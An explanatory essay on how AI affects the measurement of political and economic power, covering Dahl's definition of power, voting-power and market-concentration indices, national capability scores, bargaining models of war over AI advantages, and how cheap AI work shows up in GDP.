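# How AI affects the measurement of political and economic power

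## What power is and what it takes to measure it

Nobody can observe political or economic power directly. Historians, economists, regulators and intelligence services instead measure things such as soldiers, economic output, wages, market shares and votes, and assume that these numbers track who can get their way. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does work which used to require human judgment, is a reason to check that assumption. Some of the resources that matter for AI, such as specialised chips, have little history as sources of power, and some older ones, such as a large workforce, may become less important.

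An outsider who wants to know whether an AI company, a government or the general public has gained power over the past year has to decide what to count. Allan Dafoe raised an early version of this question in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda on the politics of advanced AI. He named computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the likely inputs to AI progress. He asked whether researchers could measure these inputs, or at least find useful proxies (countable things that stand in for what nobody can observe directly), and how the amounts differ and change across organisations and countries. Those measurements would show what an organisation has to build AI with, but not whom it can influence. Measuring power also requires a definition of it, and scholars have not agreed on one. Drezner (2019) remarks that students of international relations treat power as the defining concept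 of their discipline but have no consensus about what it means.

### Power as a relation between two actors

Most definitions of power derive from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as people's chance to realise their will "even against the resistance of others", in the translation given in Who Rules America?'s *Studying Power*. Robert Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power* gave a more measurable definition, in which A's power over B is A's ability to get B to do what B would not otherwise do. This definition depends on what B would have done without A. If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A police officer who turns the same traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have taken a different route.

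An invented case illustrates the parts of the definition. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, wants a national parliament to reject a bill that would require a licence to train large models. The company's *bases* of power are all the resources it could draw on, including cash, computing capacity, the models that ministries already use, and its standing with voters. Dahl calls a base inert because it changes nobody's behaviour until someone exploits it. The *means* are the ways of exploiting it, such as threatening to withdraw the models from the ministries or promising to build a data centre in a swing district. The *scope* is the part of parliament's behaviour that the company can affect, which might include the licensing vote and some purchasing decisions, but probably not pensions.

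The *degree* of power (Dahl wrote "amount") is a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

If parliament would reject the bill with probability 0.4 when the company stays silent and 0.7 when it makes its threat, M is 0.3. A value of 0 means the threat makes no difference, so it gives the company no power over this vote. A value of 1 means parliament is certain to reject the bill if threatened and certain not to reject it otherwise. M can also be negative. If the threat angers members and lowers the chance of rejection from 0.4 to 0.2, M is −0.2. Dahl accepts that this "negative power" can exist, and gives the example of a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday morning but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

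Dahl adds two conditions that seem trivial but matter in practice: A's act must come before B's response, and the two must be connected. If every policy a company president announces came from the head of sales, employees' instant obedience does not show that the president is powerful. Likewise, if the minister had decided to drop the licensing bill before the AI company made its threat, the threat did not cause that decision.

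Two further dimensions complete the list, and at least one proposed index of power in the AI sector starts from this list. *Domain* is the number and importance of the actors whom A can influence, such as one parliament or twenty. *Cost* is what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up to comply. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, traces the interest in costs to the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1962 papers Dahl welcomed as a highly important addition. Baldwin complains that later writers have neglected costs. His complaint seems fair, because a developer that can defeat the bill with a phone call is more powerful than one that must give up a year of government revenue to do it, although M may be 0.3 for both.

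The claim that "AI companies are gaining power" is therefore too incomplete to test. Baldwin argues in an earlier article, *Power Analysis and World Politics*, that a statement about power has to specify or at least imply "who is influencing whom with respect to what". Even complete statements may not be comparable. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them had more power without first deciding to treat the two relationships as comparable, because there is no valid way to combine scope, number of people and change in probability into a single scale. The same problem arises in ranking a company that can defeat one bill against a company that can slightly change the reading habits of fifty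 million people.

### Power that leaves less to observe

In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of the city of New Haven, Dahl looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. As Baldwin recounts, he judged the most influential people to be those whose proposals succeeded, and found that they were different people in each area. This method works as long as power can be seen in decisions. A critic can reply that the most powerful people in a city may never have to fight a proposal, because nobody makes one they would oppose.

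In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called this nondecision-making, the practice of restricting actual decisions to "safe" issues. A year earlier, they had ascribed power to anyone who "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts" (quoted by FutureLearn). Such agenda-setting became known as the second face of power. Their example comes from a study of a small American town, where school administrators kept quiet about real grievances because they knew the town's rural values, its habit of deciding everything unanimously and the kind of people who led it. In the licensing case, the equivalent is a parliament in which no member drafts the bill because each expects the company to respond by taking its planned data center elsewhere, so an observer counting the company's legislative victories would find none.

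Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is a "nonevent" that nobody can observe, but replied that an investigator can still find the latent issue and the barriers that suppress it. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) rejects this reply, arguing that the concept mixes covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works, and does not help empirical research. Bachrach and Baratz's reply seems good enough for case studies, where a patient researcher can interview the member who thought about a licensing bill and gave up, but it is much less useful for producing a figure for forty parliaments every year.

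Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He suggested that the supreme exercise of power is "to get others to have the desires you want them to have" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4*, 2013). The most effective use of power, he wrote, is "to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Lukes on power*, 2010). If voters and members of parliament learned most of what they know about AI from the company's own chatbot, and came to regard licences as pointless, interviews would turn up no suppressed grievance. To detect the company's power, the researcher would have to know what these people would have wanted without the chatbot, which no archive records.

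The difficulty also arises outside AI. Lukes drew on a study of Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with badly polluted air, and treated their acquiescence as a case of domination. Baldwin points out that Lukes assumed there was no trade-off between pollution and unemployment. If cleaner air would have meant fewer jobs, the workers may have understood their interests well. In the second edition of his book, in 2005, Lukes accepted that people have multiple, conflicting interests. He also gave up the claim that power always harms those subject to it; counterexamples include seat belts and teaching. So researchers cannot identify this kind of power by looking for harm either.

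Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 definition of power covers all three faces, including agenda-setting and preference-shaping, and that the dispute was about methods and operational measures. Lukes has since agreed that the definition covers all three, though he finds it too broad. Textbooks usually present agenda-setting and preference-shaping as discoveries that showed Dahl's concept to be too narrow, but Baldwin's reading is more useful for measurement because the quantity to estimate is still a difference between two probabilities. The three faces differ in how much evidence is available for that estimate. A vote leaves a public record, an abandoned bill leaves a few witnesses, and a wish that never formed leaves no evidence.

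### Why a resource is not yet power

Even with these obstacles, counting the bases of power is no substitute for measuring power itself. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate this with the case of an armed sentry. The sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and he halts. But the man is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and he would have stopped for an unarmed one. Another man ignores the order and rushes the gate, and the sentry shoots him. The sentry has used force but has failed to get the compliance he wanted. In neither case does the gun give the sentry power, as Bachrach and Baratz use the word. They suggest that the United States may have mistaken the instruments of power for power itself when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's government during the Chinese civil war.

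Voting provides an exact example of how power can differ from votes. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. In *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, Brodie (2011) notes that power in this famous example is distributed very differently from votes. The difference can be measured with the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. *Calculating Power* (LibreTexts) explains how to compute it. List every winning coalition, count how often each party is critical (the coalition would lose without it), and divide each party's count by the total for all parties.

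| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | only the party with 50 |

The largest party is critical three times and the other two once each, so their shares of power are 60, 20 and 20 percent. The party with 49 seats has as much voting power as the party with one. An AI company that wants to defeat the licensing bill would gain as much by winning over the single member as by winning over the party of 49, probably at lower cost. Some voters can even have no power at all. In an example from Moravian University's *Calculating Power*, six districts have votes in one body. Hempstead's two districts and Oyster Bay are each critical 16 times out of 48. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove are never critical, because a coalition wins if and only if it includes at least two of the three larger districts.

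The index is also limited because it is calculated from the voting rules alone. The rules determine which parties could be decisive, but whether they will be depends on politics. The index therefore gives a coalition of enemies the same weight as a coalition of allies. If the parties with 50 and 49 seats refuse ever to vote together, only the coalition of 50 and 1 remains, and the party with 49 seats has no power.

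### From concept to proxy to data

To measure power, a researcher defines the concept (who has power over whom, and in what matter), picks a proxy for it, and collects data on the proxy. The *validity* of a measure is how closely it tracks what it is meant to measure, and it can fail in at least four ways.

A proxy for power may be invalid from the start. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 United States senators by their influence over foreign policy and over tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. In essence, they compared how often the Senate passed a measure when a given senator voted for it and when he voted against it. Dahl himself pointed out that a senator who took no position, guessed which side would win and voted with it would rank at the very top without having influenced anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. He added a variant, the satellite, who always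 follows one powerful colleague and so gets the same rank. The same method would overstate the influence of an AI company that endorsed each bill just before it passed.

The data needed to measure power may not exist. Dahl needed a record of what senators did before each vote, including when they did nothing. Nobody had kept one, and reconstructing it for eight years looked nearly impossible, so he used roll-call votes instead. He concluded that if such data do not exist for the Senate, whose work is relatively visible and well documented, they are unlikely to exist for most other institutions. Records of private talks between an AI company and a ministry are surely even less likely to exist.

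People may also learn to manipulate a proxy. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only those bills that a majority will like. All of them become law, but this perfect record is not evidence of power over Congress. Once commentators score presidents by that record, every president has a reason to behave this way. Similarly, a company that wants to look weak can pay a trade association to lobby for it if watchdogs count only the lobbying expenses that the company reports under its own name.

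Finally, a proxy may stay accurate while its link to power changes. A trade union's membership is a fair guide to its bargaining power as long as employers need the members' work. If machines take over that work, the union may correctly report the same membership for years while its threat to strike weakens. This failure is arguably the most dangerous of the four, because nothing in the data shows it, and it also seems to be the one AI is most likely to cause.

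Dahl wrote that researchers may have to use "defective measures" of power, but if they compare those measures with a clear concept of power, they will at least know where the defects are.

### A worked case: market concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is a measure that economists and competition authorities use for the concentration of a market. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms:

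HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If each firm's percentage share of the market is squared and the squares are added, four firms with 25 percent each score 2,500. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, the maximum, and a market of very many small firms scores close to 0. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight, so four firms with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent score 5,200, more than twice the score of four equal firms.

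The arithmetic is settled, but people disagree about what to put into it and what to infer from the result. The result depends on where they draw the boundary of the market. If the four equal firms turn out to compete with four foreign firms of the same size, each share falls to 12.5 percent and the HHI to 1,250, though no firm has grown or shrunk. The result also depends on what they count. For the three-party parliament, the formula gives 4,902 when applied to seats and 4,400 when applied to shares of voting power, which are 60, 20 and 20 percent. Counting seats makes the party with 49 seats look nearly equal to the largest party, though it has only a third of that party's voting power. Market shares can mislead in the same way, because a firm with 10 percent of sales may be easy to replace or may make the one component that all its rivals need.

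## Power between states, and how misjudging it can lead to war

Market shares at least come in a single unit. A government that compares itself with a rival has to add up soldiers, steel and money, which have none in common. The best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on conflict, publishes. It has six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. A state's score is the average of its six shares of the world total:

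CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

Suppose a hypothetical state has 4 percent of the world's people, 6 percent of its city dwellers, 7 percent of its soldiers, 40 percent of its military spending, 5 percent of its iron and steel and 16 percent of its energy consumption. Its score is the average of these six shares, which is 13 percent, or 0.13. To compare two states, scholars usually divide one state's score by the sum of both. Against a rival that scores 0.20, this state's capability ratio is 0.13 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.39, so it looks weaker even though it accounts for 40 percent of the world's military spending.

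Weighting resources equally is also a choice. It means that one percent of the world's steel counts as much as one percent of its military spending, which no theory requires. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, argues that there is no standard for weighing such resources against each other, so any single score of national power depends on arbitrary decisions about what to count. This is a larger version of Dahl's problem of comparing a professor with a police force.

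In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) count a country's assets but ignore its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and defend it. During the Opium Wars, China had more than twice Britain's GDP and an army of 800,000, but it lost to an expedition of 7,000. Beckley instead estimates net resources with a simple proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. If one country produces 200 with 20 people and another produces 100 with 2, the first has twice the GDP but scores 200 × 10 = 2,000, while the second scores 100 × 50 = 5,000.

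Beckley's proxy for power multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population. Squaring magnifies any error in GDP. Kitchen recalls that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent when the country revised its national accounts in 2014. The revision did not make Nigeria more powerful, but it would have raised its score on Beckley's formula to about 3.6 times the previous level.

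*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the capability ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarized disputes ended. These disputes are confrontations in which states threaten, display or use force. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build another measure from the same underlying data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude. The raw counts evidently contain information about who will prevail, but the standard formula loses most of it.

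The choice of measure also affected conclusions about war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study using their DOE score and, contrary to its original conclusions, found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. In 18 other analyses of pairs of states, replacing the standard measure with the DOE score usually made the statistical models fit better.

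A measure of power that predicts outcomes poorly is not necessarily a bad measure. Kitchen points out that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, even though the United States failed to get what it wanted. Measures also predict poorly partly because of what they omit. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which examines the Russo-Japanese War, the war in Afghanistan and the war in Ukraine, argues that comparisons of CINC or GDP assume each side will mobilize its whole economy, and that they leave out readiness and the ability to project force abroad. The DOE score relies on a model that learned from past disputes how soldiers and steel relate to victory, so it will be wrong if AI changes that relation.

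### What AI does to the six components

Three of the six components of the CINC score are headcounts. If the invented state replaces half its soldiers with drones and its army stays equally strong, its score still falls from 13.0 to about 12.4 percent. Total and urban population have served as rough proxies for recruits, workers and taxpayers, and they too become less accurate as machines take over the work.

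Beckley's formula would handle this better, since a country that doubled its output with the same population would quadruple its score. That increase could easily be too large, because the state would gain much less power if the extra output belonged to a few companies that the government could not tax or command.

AI explains only part of the weakness of headcounts as a measure of power. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy and a small population. South Korea has over twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China roughly 50 times as many. Before 1945, it would have been helpless against a determined great power without a strong ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.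 Population and GDP therefore stopped being good proxies for one important kind of power, the ability to resist conquest, decades ago, at least for states with nuclear weapons.

Military spending measures what a country puts into its military. As Kitchen notes, it rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement, none of which adds to a country's strength, and a year's budget leaves out weapons bought in earlier years. Software adds a new difficulty because much of the relevant money is outside the military budget. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, report that the United States spent $78.1 billion on defense research and development in 2016, over seven times as much as all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Private American investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and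 the largest owners of data centers were spending several times that in 2025.

It would be a mistake to count either none or all of this private money as American military strength. Most of it pays for commercial products, but the armed forces can buy access to the results cheaply. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, mention recent awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, which is very little compared with what the companies spent to build their models. Stealing a model would be cheaper still, and Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the 2025 collection, warns that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. A government that stole a model would become much more capable with almost no increase in its recorded spending.

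The industrial components suit an age of battleships and tanks. Data centers count toward one of them, energy consumption, but electricity used to train a model counts the same as electricity used to heat a building. If new data centers raised the invented state's share of world energy use from 16 to 17 percent, its CINC score would rise from 13.0 to 13.2. Steel production makes up a sixth of the index, but computing capacity has no component of its own.

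Pruet and colleagues propose two measures to fill the gap. *National Inference Compute* would be the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality (inference means running a trained model). *Compute Mobilization Latency* would be the time between a political decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose and that capacity being ready. A country with a huge number of chips scattered among private owners may do worse in a crisis than a rival with fewer chips and closer links to its armed forces. Measuring latency addresses the objection in *Deficiency of Disparity* because it requires estimating mobilization instead of assuming it.

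Neither measure would show how useful the output was. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which in a single day could generate several times as much text as all the books ever written. They thought that, as of February 2026, this capacity had not yet transformed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them.

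### Why adoption may matter more than invention

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) considers the possibility that nobody has found the right way to use a technology. He compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible, and thinks AI's effect on the balance of power will depend more on how organizations adopt it than on who invents it.

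His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. That navy was the world's best at operating battleships, and its admirals at first saw the carrier as a platform for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. A count of carriers in the early years would not have shown this difference.

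Horowitz's *adoption capacity theory* uses financial cost and organizational disruption to explain how fast a military innovation spreads and whom it helps. The financial cost depends partly on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial or purely military basis. Within the organization, an air force run by fighter pilots may resist a system that makes them less important, and a military that already believes it leads the world will find it hard to make the case for change.

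The theory's forecast for AI depends on which military applications turn out to be important. If they closely resemble civilian ones, they should spread quickly and give the first country to use them little lasting advantage. If they come from secret military research, or need so much computing power that only the richest countries can afford them, the leaders will pull further ahead. Horowitz was writing about systems built for one task, and some of his evidence is now out of date. He cites surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a system to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. The argument about organizations has held up much better. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is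 wired shut.

If adoption of AI determines a state's power, outsiders need to observe training, doctrine and promotions, which are harder to count than chips. Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior national security officials, mostly pose questions rather than make forecasts. They ask whether computing capacity will become a decisive resource, and whether a nation with ten times its adversary's capacity could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They do not know how much computing is needed to reach the capabilities that matter, how quickly its cost will fall, or whether a rival could make important discoveries inside a data center with almost nothing visible from outside. OpenAI sells the technology whose strategic importance the paper discusses, so the framing calls for some caution, but leaving the questions open seems right.

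Three NATO countries and Russia rely on missile submarines as a central part of their nuclear deterrents, because an enemy cannot reliably find them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American submarines first goes to sea, the field would have made a century of progress. A count of submarines would not show that their value as a deterrent had collapsed. Yet experts disagree about whether AI will speed science up or slow it down. Pruet and colleagues quote two researchers who fear that better predictions from incorrect theories could slow it down, and a chief executive at Microsoft who hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry into 25.

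### Why disagreement about strength can cause war

A government that misjudges its rival's power can start a war. The usual explanation is the bargaining model that Fearon published in 1995. Two states dispute something valuable that they could divide, such as a territory. War would give the winner all of it, but both sides would lose lives and money. Because of these losses, some division must exist that both would prefer to war, and Fearon's question is why they sometimes fail to agree on one.

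The territory has a value of 1, and A would win a war for it with probability p. War would do damage c(A) to A and c(B) to B, in the same units. A can expect p − c(A) from fighting, so it will accept any share at least that large. B can expect (1 − p) − c(B), so it will concede to A any share up to p + c(B). If both put A's chance of winning at 0.70 and war would do 0.10 of damage to each, both would do better with any division that gives A between 0.60 and 0.80 than with war.

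Now suppose they disagree. A still thinks it would win with probability 0.70, but B puts A's chance at only 0.45. A demands at least 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. B offers at most 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. No settlement exists, though both sides are behaving sensibly given what they believe. In general, bargaining fails in this way when the difference between the two estimates is larger than the combined costs of war:

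p(A's estimate) − p(B's estimate) > c(A) + c(B)

Here the difference of 0.25 exceeds the combined costs of 0.20. If war cost each side 0.15, A would settle for 0.55 and B would offer up to 0.60, so they could still reach a settlement despite the same disagreement.

The two governments have good reasons not to compare evidence, even though that is the obvious remedy. A weak state gains by bluffing, so its rival will discount whatever it says. A strong state may also lose its advantage by proving it exists. If A's confidence comes from secret access to B's command network, for example, showing B the evidence lets B cut off that access.

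This is an *information problem*, and better measurement could solve it. A *commitment problem*, by contrast, can cause war even when the two sides agree on every number. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 1. Both agree that A's chance of winning is 0.45 today, and that an AI program will raise it to 0.85 next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 10 × 0.55 − 1 = 4.5. If B waits, A could expect 9 × 0.85 − 1 = 6.65 from a war over the remaining nine years, so A will not accept less than that, which leaves B at most 2.35. Even if A also gives B the whole of the first year's yield, B gets at most 3.35 by waiting, so it attacks now.

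A would promise B half of everything, since war now is worth only 3.5 to A. But B has no reason to expect A to keep the promise once A is strong. More accurate intelligence would not solve this problem, and might make war more likely by making B more certain that A will grow stronger.

Patell and Guest describe two reasons the United States would struggle to make such a promise believable. The gains from breaking it could outweigh any ordinary penalty, such as a damaged reputation. The people in charge, or their intentions, may also change, so even an honest promise by today's government is little evidence of what the next one will do. A commitment that made abuse physically difficult would be more convincing, but several of the methods they consider depend on technology that does not exist.

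### Does AI widen the disagreement?

Some researchers argue that AI could make war more likely because states would find it hard to measure each other's strength. Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, contrasts AI with nuclear forces, whose missiles and deployments rivals can see. Progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. She thinks the danger comes more from this ambiguity than from the capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that AI "escapes easy counting" and add that existing tests of models are imprecise. Two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and people and concludes that strength would be hard to judge there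 too, partly because such a war would have no precedent. Governments that used new AI weapons against each other would also have little experience to go on.

These arguments establish that rivals will be uncertain, but war in the model requires both sides to be too optimistic. Uncertainty can just as easily make both too pessimistic. If the beliefs in the example were reversed, so that A put its own chance of winning at 0.45 and B put A's chance at 0.70, A would accept 0.35 and B would concede up to 0.80. That leaves more room for a settlement than if they had agreed on A's chance.

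Fearon argues that if AI makes military networks easier to penetrate, commanders will not know whether their own systems are compromised and will have less confidence in complex operations. He suggests this could be "a mild force for peace". In the example, if doubt about its own networks lowers A's estimate of its chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.60, A will settle for 0.50, which is less than the most B will offer, 0.55.

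He acknowledges that his argument requires both sides to have roughly equal doubts. Rendall and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a government enters a confrontation without knowing that an attacker has already compromised its systems, so both sides stay confident. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often such intrusions are discovered, and there is no good way to know that in advance.

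As a remedy, Kreps proposes a quick and open transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. She argues that this would be safer than a long and murky one if governments could observe how much computing their rivals use and the results of published tests. AGI might also help rivals to simulate a crisis and agree on its likely consequences. In the model, a shared forecast could make a settlement possible even if it were inaccurate, because it would bring the two estimates of p together. But both governments would have to trust it, and a state that expects secrecy to give it an advantage has little reason to take part, as Kreps concedes. Brundage, by contrast, thinks that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

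Kreps cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and repeatedly came into crisis, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Yet the two powers never fought a direct war in those years, which shows that deep uncertainty can persist without one. Carroll and Kenkel's result also suggests that the visible counts were never as informative as they looked. AI may make strength harder to judge, but the standard measure could not reliably predict who would win even before AI.

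### Would a state start a war to stop a rival's AI?

The most discussed danger is a preventive attack, which a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The argument for expecting one starts from the commitment problem. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a strong version of the first premise, that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans. Disempowerment here means that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would see waiting as a terrible option.

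The risk of war then depends heavily on how suddenly the advantage would arrive. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between AI capabilities that improve gradually as resources grow and capabilities that jump. In the ten-year example, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.45 to 0.85. If it were going to rise only to 0.50, A could give B the first year's yield, and B would be sure of at least 3.5 more from the remaining nine years. That would bring B's total to at least 4.5, so it would gain nothing by attacking. Pruet and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas such as hacking and could make some military advantages sudden and leave others gradual.

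Leaders may not believe in the threat. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Mueller, a RAND researcher and another contributor to the 2025 collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its progress. He adds that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then copy the results through espionage and put them to better use.

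Patell and Guest break a rival's fear into three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government that gave each belief a probability of one half, given the ones before it, would put the overall danger at one in eight. Such a government is much easier to reassure than one that is certain of all three.

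Scepticism about a rival's AI can still lead to war, however. Suppose A's leaders think their new AI systems will win a war for them, while B's leaders regard the same systems as hype. B has no motive for a preventive attack, so the commitment problem disappears. But A now estimates its chances of winning at 0.70, while B estimates them at 0.45. This disagreement creates the information problem again, and no settlement is acceptable to both.

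An attack might also fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes a proposal under which each great power would threaten to cripple the other's AI projects if they came too close to superintelligence. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The uncertainty that may cause miscalculation in a crisis therefore also makes it hard to decide when to launch a preventive attack.

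The strongest reply is nuclear deterrence, which works in the bargaining model by raising the costs of war. If the combined costs exceed the whole value of the territory, a settlement is possible however much the two sides disagree about who would win, because their estimates of the probability cannot differ by more than 1. In the ten-year example, a war that cost B 6 instead of 1 would leave it with 5.5 − 6 = −0.5, which is worse than giving up the territory without a fight.

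Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to remove this restraint. It would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to work together without a realistic test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys, hide mobile launchers or place weapons where the attacker would not look. He cites a colleague who observed that countries worried about their submarines being detected in the oceans could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by boat.

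This seems a convincing answer to the fear of outright conquest, and it limits how much any measure of AI capability could show about power between nuclear states. But Fearon accepts that AI could still help a country seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. He also describes conflicts between nuclear powers as auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win, and a government that believes its survival is at stake will accept a high risk. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and was already a likely site of conflict between China and the United States.

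Estimates of the danger therefore vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the strategy of threatened sabotage, at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and other RAND researchers at the low end. Open war between nuclear powers over AI alone looks unlikely on the present arguments. Sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination look more likely, because they can require little of the attacker and the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible. Mueller notes that when an attack takes little to carry out, even a tiny chance of success may make it worth trying.

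## Economic power: output, income shares and market shares

Most comparisons of national power use GDP, but GDP measures only output, which is one of three things that people call economic power. The other two are a large share of income or wealth and the ability to set the terms on which others deal with a country or company. The three often go together, but a country, company or person can have one without the others. A million wheat farmers produce a lot but still have to accept the world price. An heir who keeps a fortune in government bonds receives a large income and may never influence anyone. The only maker of a cheap valve can stop an industry, although its sales are a tiny part of GDP.

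Economists measure the distribution of income and wealth with the *labor share*, the fraction of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, and *wealth shares*, such as the fraction of household wealth that the richest 1 percent own. They measure the ability to set terms with *markups*, which compare a price with the cost of producing one more unit, and with measures of market concentration such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Output and income are bases of power, but only the ability to set terms is power in Dahl's sense, because it concerns what a seller can get a customer to do.

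### Work that drops out of GDP

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. "Final" means the buyer uses them rather than turning them into something else for sale. Whether cheap AI work disappears from GDP therefore depends on who buys it.

Suppose a couple used to pay a lawyer $1,000 to write a contract for their own use, and now pays $5 for the computing to produce the same document. Nominal GDP falls by $995, at least until the couple spends the savings and the lawyer finds other work. Real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, need not fall. Statisticians will record an unchanged quantity if they treat the new contract as the same product at a 99.5 percent lower price. But if they record one fewer legal service and $5 more of software, they will wrongly report a fall in output.

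Now suppose the buyer is a bakery that sells $10,000 of bread, and the contract is the only thing it buys from another firm.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the contract's supplier | $1,000 | $5 |
| Wages and profits at the bakery | $9,000 | $9,995 |
| Contribution to GDP | $10,000 | $10,000 |

GDP does not change, because it included only the bread. But the lawyer loses $1,000, the AI provider gains $5 and the bakery's owners gain $995. If competitors force the bakery to cut its prices by $995 in total, GDP falls in dollars, but statisticians track the price of bread, so they will see that people are eating as much of it as before.

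*AI Dark Output*, an essay from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, overlooks this distinction. "Dark output" means valuable AI work that official statistics miss or distort, which SemiAnalysis thinks could become the majority of economic activity. In the essay's example, a firm that used to buy a $10,000 personnel service does the work itself for $10 of computing, and GDP falls by $9,990. But that firm is like the bakery, so its savings reappear as profit or lower prices. The example would work for a household. It would also work for a ministry, because national accountants value most government services at what they cost to provide.

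The essay is more convincing about prices. Legal advice can't be counted in units the way screws can, so statisticians estimate the quantity of a service by dividing what customers spent by a price index. The index is reliable only if it follows the same product as the price falls. According to SemiAnalysis, a basic will became cheaper by less than 5 percent a year for decades, which caused a small error each year. A drop from $150 to 50 cents in a single year would remove the transaction from the data. The surveyed price of lawyers' work might then rise, because lawyers would handle only the difficult documents.

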